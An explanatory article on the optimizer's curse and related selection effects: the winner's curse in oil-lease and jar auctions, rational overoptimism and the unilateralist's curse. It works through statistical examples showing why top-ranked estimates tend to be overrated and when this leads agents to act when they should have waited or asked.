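# The Optimizer's Curse and Overconfident Action by Well-Meaning Agents

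## Estimates, choices and well-meaning optimizers

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of an option chosen for its high estimated value to be worth less than that estimate. The idea comes from decision analysis, a branch of management science in which analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the highest. Because their time and money are limited, the estimates contain errors. An option can rank first because it is good or because it was greatly overestimated, and usually both play a part. Whoever takes the top option should therefore expect some disappointment, even if the analysts have no bias toward optimism.

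Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), which opens with a story about an executive. A team of analysts has just presented a complex study to her and recommended an innovative investment. They say it carries some risk but has a large, positive expected net present value (the average of its possible payoffs in today's money). She is inclined to agree, but she remembers that following such advice in the past led to somewhat disappointing results. She finds nothing unfair in the analysis but is still skeptical, and Smith and Winkler ask whether she is right to be.

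Over a long run of projects, good and bad luck should roughly cancel, so bad luck could explain one or two disappointments but not a steady shortfall. The first other explanation that comes to mind is the people who made the forecasts. Rasmusen (1992) reports a survey on capital budgeting in which 80% of respondents felt that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were overstated. Of these, 37% thought the forecasters had overstated revenue intentionally, and 36% blamed the forecasters' inexperience.

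Smith and Winkler also think the executive's doubt is justified, but they don't fault her analysts. The analysts estimated the value of several alternatives and brought her only the one with the highest estimate. This selection favored alternatives they had happened to overestimate.

It is hard to measure how much real disappointment comes from selection, because nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have been worth. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, built statistical models to get around this and fitted them to data on 5,610 transportation infrastructure projects. Of a total cost overrun of $2.77 billion, they attribute only about 24% to systematic bias, which covers both overoptimism and deliberate misstatement, and most of the rest to selection. The split depends on the models, and results for roads may not carry over to innovative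 investments. Still, it suggests that the executive could be right to doubt the forecast even if the forecasters were honest and unbiased.

### True values, estimates and priors

The argument uses a few statistical terms, which an everyday choice can introduce. A woman wants to take her parents out for their anniversary. She has a list of twelve restaurants, each with nine reviews that score it from one to ten.

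Suppose dinner at one restaurant is worth 8 to the family four times out of five, and 3 the rest of the time, when the chef is away. The *expected value* of a dinner there is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7. Any single dinner will be worth either 8 or 3, but a long series of dinners would average about 7.

Smith and Winkler define the *true value* of an option as the expected value an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. The daughter could get close to it by taking her parents to the same restaurant a few hundred times. A company might have to spend millions to find the true value of an investment, so it buys a $50,000 study instead. The decision analyst S. N. Tani objected to the word "true" in 1978 because such a value is subjective and depends on what the decision maker knows. Smith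 and Winkler keep the word because it is natural and standard. The choice of word matters little, since their argument only requires that there be some quantity being estimated.

The daughter's *estimate* for each restaurant is the average of its nine reviews. The random error in that average is *noise*, usually measured by its standard deviation, which is roughly the size of a typical error. If individual diners' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 around the true value, averages of nine have a standard deviation of 1.5/√9, or 0.5. An estimate is *unbiased* if its errors average to zero for any given true value. Her estimates are unbiased if the reviewers are a fair sample of diners with her parents' tastes. If the owners' cousins wrote some of the reviews, the estimates are biased, and adding more reviews from cousins would not remove the bias.

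She has lived in the town for years, so she has a rough idea of how good its restaurants are before she reads any reviews. Suppose their true values form a bell curve around 7.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. This distribution, which she holds before seeing a restaurant's score, is called a *prior*. One restaurant on her list has an average score of 8.2. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, combines the prior with this score to give a new expected true value, the *posterior mean*. The restaurants' true values vary about as much as the scores' errors do. If those errors also follow a bell curve, the prior mean and the score count equally, so the posterior mean is 7.6, halfway between 7.0 and 8.2.

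An unbiased score of 8.2 can point to a true value of 7.6. In a very large town of this sort, restaurants whose true value is 8.2 get scores that average 8.2, which is what "unbiased" means. But the true values of all the restaurants that scored 8.2 average only 7.6, because restaurants with a true value that high are rare, and merely decent ones with a lucky batch of reviewers are more common. Someone choosing a restaurant sees only the scores, so she needs to know the average true value of restaurants with a given score. Unbiased estimates don't guarantee that this average equals the score.

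If the daughter books the table expecting an 8.2, she should expect the true value to be 0.6 lower. Here, *overrating* means that gap, the estimate of the chosen option minus its true value. Smith and Winkler call it disappointment, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, also calls it regret.

### What makes an optimizer well-meaning

A *well-meaning optimizer* is an agent, such as a person, a company or a piece of software, that aims at what is good for those it serves and picks what it judges best for them. In the basic case, its estimates are unbiased and it picks the option with the highest estimate. The daughter is an example, since she wants her parents to have a good evening, looks up honest scores and books the restaurant with the highest one. An agent that takes estimates at face value in this way is a *naive optimizer*, whatever its motives. A swindler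 can therefore be a naive optimizer, and a well-meaning agent can avoid being one by discounting its estimates before it chooses.

The definition rules out bad aims, indifference and wishful thinking as explanations when the daughter's choice turns out badly. She does not steer her parents to a restaurant that pays her a commission, or spitefully pick one they would hate. She cares how the evening goes, so she does not just book the nearest table. Nor has she set her heart on the new fish place and read its reviews generously, because that would bias her estimates, and the definition requires them to be unbiased.

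Real agents seldom meet this ideal. Optimism and selection can inflate the same forecast, as they did in Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's accounting. The idealized agent is meant to hold everything else fixed, so that any remaining overrating is *selection error*, the part produced by choosing the highest estimate. The definition deliberately leaves open whether the agent knows how noisy its estimates are. The daughter may never have thought about how reliable nine reviews are, or she may have thought about it and booked anyway, and that difference will matter a good deal when we consider blame.

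Charity is an obvious place to find such agents, because giving well means comparing estimates of how much good each program does. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the executive's question to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organization that evaluates charities. It imagines him feeling skeptical of a complex analysis that finds astronomical expected value in work to reduce existential risks from artificial intelligence. Without questioning the analyst's sincerity, the essay answers that some skepticism is justified whenever the option under discussion is the one with the highest estimate.

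### From oil leases to a general result

The idea is older than its name and began with oil companies that were losing money. At one sale of drilling leases, Atlantic Richfield (Arco) won everything it bid on. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, the purchases strained its budget for a couple of years, and the company asked three employees, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, to work on avoiding a repeat. Their 1971 paper introduced the term "winner's curse". *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) retells their reasoning. Several companies want a tract that is worth about the same to all of them, and each has its experts estimate the value. The estimates are right on average but vary widely, so the company with the most overoptimistic experts tends to bid the most and win.

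Thaler distinguishes two forms of the winner's curse. The winning bidder may pay more than the tract is worth and lose money, or the tract may be worth less than the bidder's experts estimated, which can happen even when the bidder makes a profit. The second, milder version is the one that applies to choices without an auction.

The oil data fit this explanation but don't quite prove it. Capen and his colleagues noted that in the 1969 Alaska North Slope sale the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million, so the winners had valued the tracts very differently from their nearest rivals. A later study of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico, cited by Thaler, found an average loss of $192,128 per lease, with 62% of the leases dry. Another team reanalyzed the same sales using different assumptions about discount rates and oil prices, and concluded that the firms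 would have made money. Even so, of the 18 firms and consortiums that bid often, 12 would have earned more by scaling down all their bids.

A classroom experiment by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson, also described in Thaler's survey, shows the mechanism more clearly. They auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students' guesses averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Winners overpaid even though the typical student guessed too low, because the auction selected the highest bidder rather than a typical one. Experience does not seem to offer much protection. In a related experiment, managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts as part of their work, did no better than students.

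Keith Brown showed in 1974 that selected estimates can be too high even without rival bidders. His two-page note concerns a single firm that considers many capital projects and adopts a few. As Rasmusen summarizes it, the measurements of adopted projects will look overoptimistic because the firm does not adopt projects with low measured values. The forecasts can be unbiased across all proposals and still be too high, on average, for the adopted ones. Brown's firm estimates many projects, while in the oil auction many firms estimate one tract, but both processes select the highest estimates, which are the most likely to contain large favorable errors.

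J. Richard Harrison and James March extended this to organizations in general in 1984. They called the gap between what a decision maker expected and what then happened "postdecision surprise", and showed that it tends to be unpleasant when uncertainty is great or there are many alternatives. In Thaler's example, the more candidates an academic department interviews for a post, the better the person it hires will be, and the more likely that person is to fall short of the department's expectations.

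By 2006 the underlying ideas had been known for decades, but Smith and Winkler argued that decision analysts and management scientists still failed to appreciate the effect. They studied how large the disappointment could be and proposed Bayesian adjustment of the estimates as a remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The statistician Andrew Gelman had been working independently on a version of the problem with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, and their paper came out a year later to almost no notice. The effect still goes by several names. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), which deals with systems that learn from data how to make decisions, uses the term "winner's curse", lists "post-decision surprise" and "optimizer's curse" as other names for it in management, and classes it as an instance of regression to the mean.

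In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Gelman cautions that the optimizer is not necessarily making bad decisions, even though the naive estimate of their results is too optimistic. The daughter's choice is an example. Every restaurant on her list has nine reviews and the same prior applies to all of them, so marking the scores down doesn't change their order. She has overrated the restaurant she picked, but it is still the best bet on the list. Similarly, the executive might cut the forecast by a third and still approve the investment.

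Three questions remain about an agent who means well. Why does choosing the highest of several honest estimates lead the agent to overrate its choice, and by how much? When does this overrating not only make the forecast wrong but also lead the agent to take the wrong option, or to act when it should have waited or asked? And if the agent seriously harms people this way while wishing them only good, could it have been reckless, in the sense of knowingly taking a grave risk without justification?

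## Why the option that looks best is overrated

Suppose an agent must choose between two options with the same true value. Its estimate of each is equally likely to be $10 too high or $10 too low, and the two errors are independent. Each estimate is unbiased, but at least one is too high in three of the four equally likely cases. If the agent picks the option with the higher estimate, it overrates its choice by $10 in those three cases and underrates it by $10 in the fourth, for an average overestimate of $5.

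The agent's choice of an option is evidence that its estimate is too high. Before the agent compares the estimates, there is a 50% chance that the first one is too high. Once an observer learns that the agent chose the first option (tossing a coin if the estimates tied), that chance rises to 75%, because the agent is more likely to choose an option whose estimate is too high.

The result holds for any number of options. Ben-Haim gives a short proof that compares the chosen option, which has the highest estimate, with the truly best option, though the two may be the same.

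1. The overrating is the chosen option's estimate minus the chosen option's true value. The best option's true value is at least as high, so subtracting that instead gives a result that is no larger.
2. The chosen option's estimate is the highest of all. Putting the best option's estimate in its place again gives a result that is no larger.
3. This leaves the best option's estimate minus the best option's true value. That is the error in a single unbiased estimate, so it averages zero. The overrating is never smaller than this error, so it must average zero or more.

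Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so the error in its estimate averages zero. But the chosen option is picked partly because of its error. The average overrating is zero only if errors never make another option look best. The proof doesn't require bell curves, independent errors or equally noisy estimates, but it doesn't show how large the overrating is.

### How large the overrating is

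If several options have the same true value, and their estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors centered on zero with the same standard deviation, the highest estimate will usually be too high. With three options, the chance that all the estimates are too low is ½ × ½ × ½, so the highest is too high seven times out of eight. On average, it is too high by 0.85 standard deviations. This average is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four, and 1.54 for ten. With thirty options it is about 2, and the chance that the highest estimate is too low is less than one in a billion.

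Smith and Winkler describe options with equal true values as, in a sense, the worst case. None is better than the others, so one looks best only because of errors in the estimates. When true values differ, a high estimate is partly a sign of high value.

Suppose the executive's company is considering thirty projects. Their true values form a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of $100,000, and the noise in the analysts' estimates has a standard deviation of $50,000. The estimates vary more than the true values because they also include the noise, so their standard deviation is √(100,000² + 50,000²), or about $111,800. The highest of thirty draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking project's estimate averages $228,400.

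Noise accounts for 50,000² / (100,000² + 50,000²), or 20%, of the variance in the estimates. When the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, error also makes up, on average, 20% of any estimate's distance from the mean. So on average, $45,700 of the $228,400 is error, and the project is worth $182,700.

In general, let τ be the standard deviation of the true values and σ the noise. Let *m* be the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

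average overrating = σ² / √(τ² + σ²) × *m*

*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) derives an equivalent formula in a model of hiring panels, juries and other groups of fallible judges. If τ is zero, the formula reduces to σ × *m*, the result for equal options. The company would then overrate its choice by $102,000, so the real differences between its projects cut the overrating by more than half.

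The formula also applies to the daughter's choice of restaurant. With twelve restaurants, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for both the true values and the errors, the top score should average about 8.15, and the true value of the restaurant with that score should average about 7.6. The 8.2 she found was typical for the top of such a list.

### What makes it larger or smaller

Overrating grows slowly with the number of options. The multiplier *m* rises from 1.54 for ten options to only 2.25 for fifty. More options also usually mean a better choice. The company is better off considering thirty projects than three, even though its average overrating rises from $18,900 to $45,700, because the true value of the project it picks rises from $75,700 to $182,700.

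More noise has no such benefit. If the noise in the analysts' estimates doubles to $100,000, the top estimate rises to $288,900, but the true value of the chosen project falls to $144,400. If the noise instead halves to $25,000, the overrating falls to $12,400, about a quarter of what it was.

Averaging several people's estimates reduces only the errors they don't share. In Arbuzov's example, judges score twenty equally good AI models on a leaderboard. Each judge has tastes for or against particular models and also makes random errors. With one judge, the winner's score is 2.09 units too high. Averaging the scores of ten judges with independent tastes reduces this error to 0.66. If their tastes have a correlation of 0.9, the error falls only to 1.07, and no number of judges could bring it below 0.89.

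Errors that the options share make the forecast wrong without affecting the ranking. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field that all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but none gains an advantage over the others. In the two-option case at the start of this section, if the two errors always matched, the agent's estimate would be too high half the time and too low half the time, and the average overrating would be zero. If every pair of errors has the same positive correlation ρ, the noise that affects the ranking is σ√(1−ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it in half. Negative correlation makes the overrating worse.

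Wide gaps between true values reduce the overrating, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2006 paper included a table for three alternatives with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, where Δ is the gap and the noise is 1. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the table's figures for overrating after Tim Nieman pointed out a problem, but the chances of picking the best alternative were already correct.

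| Gap (Δ) | Overrating, as published in 2006 | Overrating, corrected | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a gap of 1.0, the agent picks the best alternative almost three times out of four and still overrates its choice by more than half the noise. The estimate tends to be too high even when the agent picks the best option, because that option is more likely to rank first when its error is favorable.

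Smith and Winkler blamed the old figures on an error in their simulation but didn't describe it. The figures are very close to the top estimate minus the value of the best alternative, rather than minus the value of the one chosen. At a gap of 1.0, the top estimate averages about 1.22 and the best alternative is worth 1.00, a difference of 0.22. But the agent sometimes picks a worse alternative, so its choice is worth only 0.68 on average. The old figures still circulate, and Ben-Haim's notes reproduced them in 2019.

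All these figures assume bell curves, which make extreme values rare. If each of the company's thirty estimates also had a 1% chance of an error that adds $1 million and a 1% chance of one that subtracts $1 million, the estimates would still be unbiased. But about one time in four, at least one of the thirty would have the upward error, and a project with that error would almost certainly top the list. That project would be no better on average than any other, and the company would overrate it by about $1 million.

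Extreme true values have the opposite effect. If one project really is worth $5 million, it will rank first, and noise of $50,000 will hardly matter. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* points out that the curse matters less when the true payoffs vary more. How much an agent should trust an astonishing estimate depends largely on whether astonishing options or astonishing mistakes are more common in that field, and the agent may not be able to tell from the estimates alone.

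An agent can overrate its choices even when it has only two options each time. Gelman considers decision trees in which chance determines the situation and the agent then picks one of two actions. The agent slightly overrates its choice in every situation, and averaging over the situations doesn't remove the excess. In a long plan, the excess adds up. Suppose a plan has a hundred steps, each with two equally good methods, and the noise in each estimate is $1,000. A planner who always takes the better-looking method overrates each step by about $560 and the whole plan by about $56,000. If she had tossed a coin at each step, her errors would mostly have canceled, leaving a typical error of $10,000 in either direction.

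### Regression to the mean

The company calculation relied on regression to the mean, which means that things with extreme measurements tend to be less extreme than they measured. This applies to every estimate, whether or not anyone acts on it, and it works in both directions. If the analysts estimate that a project is worth $200,000 less than average, it is probably only about $160,000 below, so they have underrated it. Across all thirty projects, the overrating and underrating cancel out on average.

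Estimation errors don't cancel for the optimizer, which acts only on the top estimate. Suppose the daughter had booked the nearest restaurant instead. Before looking up its score, she would have no reason to think the score too high. If the score turned out to be 8.2, she should still expect the restaurant to be a 7.6, but the score could equally well have been 5.8, and then she should expect a 6.4. Regression determines how far off an estimate is likely to be, and choosing the maximum ensures that the agent acts on one that is likely to be too high. Arbuzov applies the same reasoning to promotions. Employees tend to do worse after a promotion partly because firms promote people after unusually good results, some of which were luck.

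Regression to the mean also requires a population with a mean. Ben-Haim's proof takes the true values as given, so it applies even to three one-off projects that don't belong to any larger group.

### The winner's curse in auctions

If the bidders for an oil tract have equally noisy estimates and each bids the same fraction of its estimate, the bidder with the largest error wins. On average, it overestimates the tract's value by 0.85 times the noise with two rivals and by 2.25 times with forty-nine. Capen, Clapp and Campbell asked how a company should feel if it won against 50 others, and in Thaler's retelling their answer was "Ill." A few years later, *On Competitive Bidding* (Oren and Williams, 1975) confirmed their hypothesis with a formal model and showed that it held much more generally.

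A company that estimates more accurately than its rivals is in less danger, but it doesn't win many auctions. Arbuzov imagines ten companies that all bid their estimates, with one company's estimate exactly right. That company wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens once in 512 auctions.

Thaler reports that in the 1969 Alaska North Slope sale, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77% of the tracts, and at least four times as much on 26%, so the wide gap between the winning and second-highest bids was not due to a few unusual tracts. For the Gulf of Mexico, researchers calculated how much firms should have scaled their bids and found a median multiplier of 0.68. Texaco would have done best to multiply its bids by 0.15.

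The jar auctions are a cleaner test because the experimenters knew each jar's true value. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, ran 48 sealed-bid auctions with 419 business students in groups of 4 to 26. The winners lost an average of $2.01 on jars worth $8. The students' guesses were too low on average, and if they had been right on average, the winners would have lost $4.88.

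The losses were far from universal, since the average winning bid was over $9 in 23 of the auctions but under $8 in 22. The students bid according to their own estimates and hardly adjusted for the number of rivals, although winning against 25 people is much stronger evidence of an overestimate than winning against 3. Thaler also describes an experiment by John Kagel and Dan Levin in which groups of three to five bidders earned about 65% of the profit that fully rational bidders would have made. Groups of six or seven lost $0.88 per auction, whereas rational bidders would have earned $4.68.

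A bidder that overrates a tract overpays for it, because the estimate determines the price. The daughter, by contrast, pays the same for dinner whether she expects an 8.2 or a 7.6. When a bidder has more rivals, it must bid higher to win, but winning is also stronger evidence that it has overestimated the tract. Thaler notes that rational bidders would avoid the curse, because they would value the tract on the assumption that they had won it. The optimizer's task is easier in one respect, because it can see all the competing estimates, while a bidder sees only its own.

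In *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?* (2025), Thaler and Imas report a similar pattern in American football, where teams that trade up for the first pick in the draft are disappointed more often than not.

Selection can do harm even with one buyer and one item. In a problem devised by Samuelson and Bazerman, a company is worth anything from $0 to $100 a share to its owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. The owners know the value and accept any bid that covers it. Most people reason that the company is worth $50 on average to the owners, and so $75 to the buyer, and bid somewhere in between. But the owners accept a bid of $60 only when the shares are worth $60 or less to them. Those shares are worth an average of $30 to the owners and $45 to the buyer, who therefore loses $15 on average. Every positive bid loses money on average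 for the same reason, yet more than 90% of the subjects made one. When 69 students played twenty rounds with feedback and real money, only five learned to bid a dollar or less. The owners do the selecting here, while in the optimizer's curse the agent does, but both mistakes come from valuing an option without considering how it was selected.

### Rational overoptimism

*Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) describes a related effect among rational agents with differing priors, each trying to choose the action most likely to succeed. An agent is more likely to choose an action whose chances of success it overestimates than one whose chances it underestimates, so agents tend to be overoptimistic about the actions they choose.

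Suppose five business strategies each have a 50% chance of success. Several managers estimate those chances, with random, independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each manager chooses the strategy she rates highest. On average, she gives it a 62% chance and the four she rejected about 47% each. When she meets a colleague who chose one of those four, she thinks he is overrating his strategy by about 15 points. He thinks the same of her, though neither has reasoned badly.

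According to Van den Steen, several familiar biases follow from this. A manager who was confident in her choice will tend to blame bad luck if it fails and credit her own judgment if it succeeds. She will also tend to overestimate her control over the outcome and expect to outperform other people. Van den Steen (2002), in *Skill or Luck?*, adds that two people's estimates of their own contributions to a joint project will often total more than 100%, and that such biases hinder learning.

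More evidence doesn't necessarily help. A later paper, *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents*, points out that people who combine information rationally give too much weight to sources whose precision they overestimate and too little to sources whose precision they underestimate. As a result, they tend to overestimate the precision of their final estimate, and this overconfidence tends to grow as they get more data.

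The arithmetic is the same as in the optimizer's curse, with disagreement in place of noise, but agents have more trouble seeing the error in their own estimates. The daughter can tell from the number of reviews that her top score is probably too high, and then adjust it. The manager's 62% already reflects everything she believes, including her prior, so she sees nothing left to adjust. She can easily detect the effect in her colleagues, but to detect it in herself she would have to give weight to their disagreement or track how often her favorite strategies succeed.

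## When an overrated option is also the wrong option

Gelman cautions that an agent that overrates its choice may still have chosen well. If an adviser ranks the executive's projects without estimating their value, she will build the same project as she would have with forecasts, but nobody can be disappointed because there is no forecast for the project to fall short of. If only the choice of project matters, it is hard to see the harm in a wrong forecast.

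The objection is correct when every option has the same prior and the errors all follow the same bell curve, because marking the estimates down then doesn't change their order. An agent who picks the highest estimate will often miss the best option, but no other rule would do better with the same information. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a blog post by titotal, simulated this case with thirty charities. Their true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the noise was 50. These are the same figures as for the executive's thirty projects, but in lives instead of thousands of dollars. Over 10,000 runs, the top-ranked charity was the best one slightly more than half the time. It typically saved about 50 fewer lives than estimated, but a donor who wanted to save the most lives should still have picked it.

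How much an option is overrated is also a poor indicator of how much worse it is than the best option. In Smith and Winkler's example of three alternatives, the overrating is largest when all three are equally good, so no choice is worse than another.

So the objection holds for the daughter's choice among twelve restaurants and for many choices like it. It fails when some estimates are noisier than others, the agent could also do nothing, the agent acts on the size of the estimate as well as the ranking, or several agents can each act alone.

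### Unequal noise

Suppose a restaurant opened last week and has a single review, a 9. One diner's score has a standard deviation of 1.5, three times that of an average of nine scores, so Bayes' rule gives it a weight of only one tenth, and the restaurant's posterior mean is 7.2. An older restaurant whose nine reviews average 8.0 has a posterior mean of 7.5. On these assumptions, the new restaurant would need a score of 12 on a 10-point scale to match it. If the daughter takes the scores at face value, she books the new restaurant. She expects too much of it, as before, but now she also passes over the restaurant with the higher expected quality.

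Options with noisy scores are also more likely to reach the top of a ranking. Suppose her list has six old restaurants, each with nine reviews and a true value of 7.2, and six new ones, each with one review and a true value of 6.8. A new restaurant will have the highest score about four times in five, so if she picks the highest scorer, her parents get a dinner worth about 6.9 on average. Picking at random would have given them an average of 7.0.

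In a second simulation, titotal made fifteen of the thirty charities "grounded", with noise of 50 as before, and the other fifteen "speculative", with noise of 200. The true effects of both kinds came from the same bell curve, with a mean of zero. A donor who took the highest estimate chose a speculative charity in 93% of the runs, and most of the time that was the wrong choice. A donor who ignored the speculative charities and chose the grounded one with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives.

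The arithmetic of the previous section explains the factor of two. The highest of fifteen draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.74 standard deviations above the mean. The top grounded estimate is therefore about 194 lives, and since four fifths of that is real, the charity saves about 155. The top speculative estimate is twice as high, at about 388 lives, but only a fifth of that is real, so that charity saves about 78 lives, half as many as the grounded one.

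This result depends on an assumption, which titotal points out, that the speculative charities' true effects vary no more than the grounded ones'. A defender of speculative causes could reply that the reason to look at them is that a few are enormously valuable. If their true effects had a standard deviation of 400 instead of 100, the best-looking speculative charity would save about 620 lives and the donor would be right to choose it. The best-looking charities of the two kinds do equally well when that standard deviation is only about 150. The donor couldn't detect this difference, because she sees only estimates, not true effects. The estimates' standard deviation would be about 224 in titotal's case and 250 at the point where the two kinds do equally well, and fifteen charities are too few to tell these apart. The simulation therefore shows that a high estimate is very weak evidence for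 speculative causes, not that they are a bad bet. The case for them has to rest on some other reason to think that their true effects vary widely.

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu had made the general point in 2012 that when some performances are much less reliable than others, an extreme one may be a sign of unreliability, in which case the top performers are not the ones to rate most highly. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, applied similar reasoning to the survival of firms. In their simulation, each of fifty firms has a skill of either 1 or 0, with equal probability, and its performance is its skill plus a fixed amount of luck. In every period, new firms replace the worst-performing tenth. The share of skilled firms keeps rising if luck follows a bell curve, but if luck follows a distribution with very long tails, the share rises at first and then falls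 back toward 50%. In the long-tailed case, firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

Bayes' rule shows why. With the long-tailed luck in the simulation, a firm whose performance is 1.6 has a 72% chance of being skilled. At a performance of 10 the chance is 55%, and at 100 it is barely above 50%. A performance of 100 has to be almost entirely luck, whether the firm's skill is 1 or 0, so it carries almost no information about skill. If luck followed a bell curve instead, a performance of 10 would make skill practically certain.

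The original objection therefore depends on more than equal noise and a shared prior. Every firm in the simulation drew its luck from the same distribution, yet the top performer was still a worse bet than firms further down. Long tails can arise when some errors are much larger than others and nobody knows in advance which ones, which is a hidden form of unequal noise. It also matters whether luck persists. When Denrell and colleagues redrew each firm's luck in every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising even with long tails, because each period was a new test. An agent with an astonishing estimate would therefore do well to make a new one from scratch, since rechecking the same figures would reveal little.

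### A default with a known value

In the examples so far, the agent had to pick something from the list. Usually it also has a default, such as waiting, doing nothing or asking someone first, and it knows fairly well what that default is worth. Its estimate of the default has hardly any noise, so chance errors can't make the default look much better than it is, as they can with every other option.

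Suppose an agent thinks of ten plans, and each plan's value is measured relative to asking first, which counts as zero. The plans' true values follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so about one plan in six is better than asking. The noise in the agent's estimates has a standard deviation of 2.

1. The estimates have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or 2.24, and the highest of ten draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best-looking plan therefore seems to be worth −1 + 1.54 × 2.24, or about +2.4.
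2. True differences account for 1² / (1² + 2²), or a fifth, of the variance in the estimates, so only a fifth of that plan's distance from the mean is real. The plan is worth about −1 + 0.2 × 3.4, or −0.3.

The ranking has worked as well as it could. None of the other nine plans is a better bet than the top one, and a plan picked at random would be worth −1. Carrying out any of them is still a mistake, because a plan would have to look worth more than +4 to be a better bet than asking. An agent that takes its estimates at face value will almost never ask, because 98% of the time at least one of the ten plans looks better than asking.

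If an agent judges plans poorly, coming up with more of them makes this problem worse before it makes it better. With one plan, the agent acts 33% of the time, with five plans 86%, and with ten nearly always. But the best-looking plan isn't really worth as much as asking until the agent has thought of about fifty.

The optimizer's curse also affects the "value added" by an analysis, which Smith and Winkler discuss and analysts like to report. This is the estimated value of the recommended option minus the estimated value of the default the company would have chosen without analysis. The agent with ten plans would report that its planning had added 2.4, when it had actually lost 0.3.

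The result in this example depends on how good the average plan is. If the plans were on average as good as asking, the best-looking one would seem to be worth +3.4 but really be worth +0.7, and the agent would be right to go ahead. The naive optimizer tends to wrongly abandon a default only where most departures from it are bad, as with changes to a machine that already works. In such cases, "leave it alone" may be good advice even from someone who knows nothing about the particular plan.

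### Acting on the size of the estimate

A ranking is enough to decide which option to take, but not how much to invest in it. Suppose a farmer has correctly picked the best crop. It will bring in $1,000 an acre, but she has to rent worse and more distant land as she expands, so planting *s* acres costs 5*s*² dollars in total. She should plant 100 acres, for a profit of $50,000. If she overrates the crop by 25%, as the company overrated its project, she plants 125 acres and still makes about $46,900. If she thinks it will bring in twice as much as it will, she plants 200 acres and makes nothing. If she overrates it fivefold, like the donor with the top speculative charity, she plants 500 acres and loses $750,000.

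Overestimating a project's value can also make a worthwhile precaution seem too expensive. The company's best-looking project had an estimated value of $228,400 and a true value of $182,700. Suppose a safety review would prevent an expected loss of $20,000 but cost a tenth of the project's value through delay. Based on the estimate, the review would cost $22,800 and not be worth doing. Its true cost is $18,300, so the company should have carried it out. The company can make this mistake even if everyone there cares enough about safety, because it overestimates the cost of the delay.

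The more an agent overrates an option, the less it will also want to check the option's true value. Suppose the agent with ten plans could learn the true value of its favorite before going ahead. A plan that looks worth +2.4 has a little more than a one-in-three chance of being better than asking. If the agent carried it out in those cases and asked in the others, it would gain about 0.2 on average instead of losing 0.3, so the check is worth about 0.5. An agent that treats +2.4 as the plan's actual value sees no point in checking. Even an agent that knows its noise is 2, but still centers its expectations on +2.4, would value the check at only about 0.1.

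Trying a plan that can be undone is a kind of check. If the agent could try its favorite plan, see how it went and undo it without loss, trying it would be worth +0.2, but if the plan can't be undone, it is worth −0.3. Whether the value is positive or negative can therefore depend only on whether the plan can be undone. Real cases lie in between, since undoing things costs money and some of the harm may come before anyone notices it.

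A further disadvantage of irreversible acts is that the agent can postpone them but can't undo them. Suppose a plan is worth −1 and the agent reconsiders it every month, each time with an independent estimate whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. The plan has only a 16% chance of looking good in any given month, but an 87% chance of looking good at least once in a year. An agent that acts the first time the plan looks good can therefore do the harm even after correctly rejecting the plan eleven times.

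### Several agents and one act

The danger is the same whether twelve agents each consider such a plan once or one agent considers it twelve times. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the version with many agents the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each decides by their own estimate of whether the step would be good overall.

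In their model, *N* agents consider an act with true value *V*. Each agent's estimate is *V* plus a random error, independent of the others' errors, and each acts if its estimate is above zero. Let *F* be the distribution of the errors, so that *F*(−*V*) is the probability that one agent's error is too small to make the act look good. Then

chance that at least one agent acts = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

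If the act is worth −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a single agent goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50% with four agents, 58% with five and 97% with twenty. In the optimizer's curse, one agent picks the highest of many estimates. Here no one chooses among the estimates, but the highest one still determines whether the act happens. This case will matter for blame because every agent in the model is unbiased and wants only the common good.

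Having more agents adds to the danger only if their errors are at least partly independent. If all twenty had read the same report and made the same mistake, they would be no more dangerous than one. The errors of twenty governments with their own advisers are presumably partly independent.

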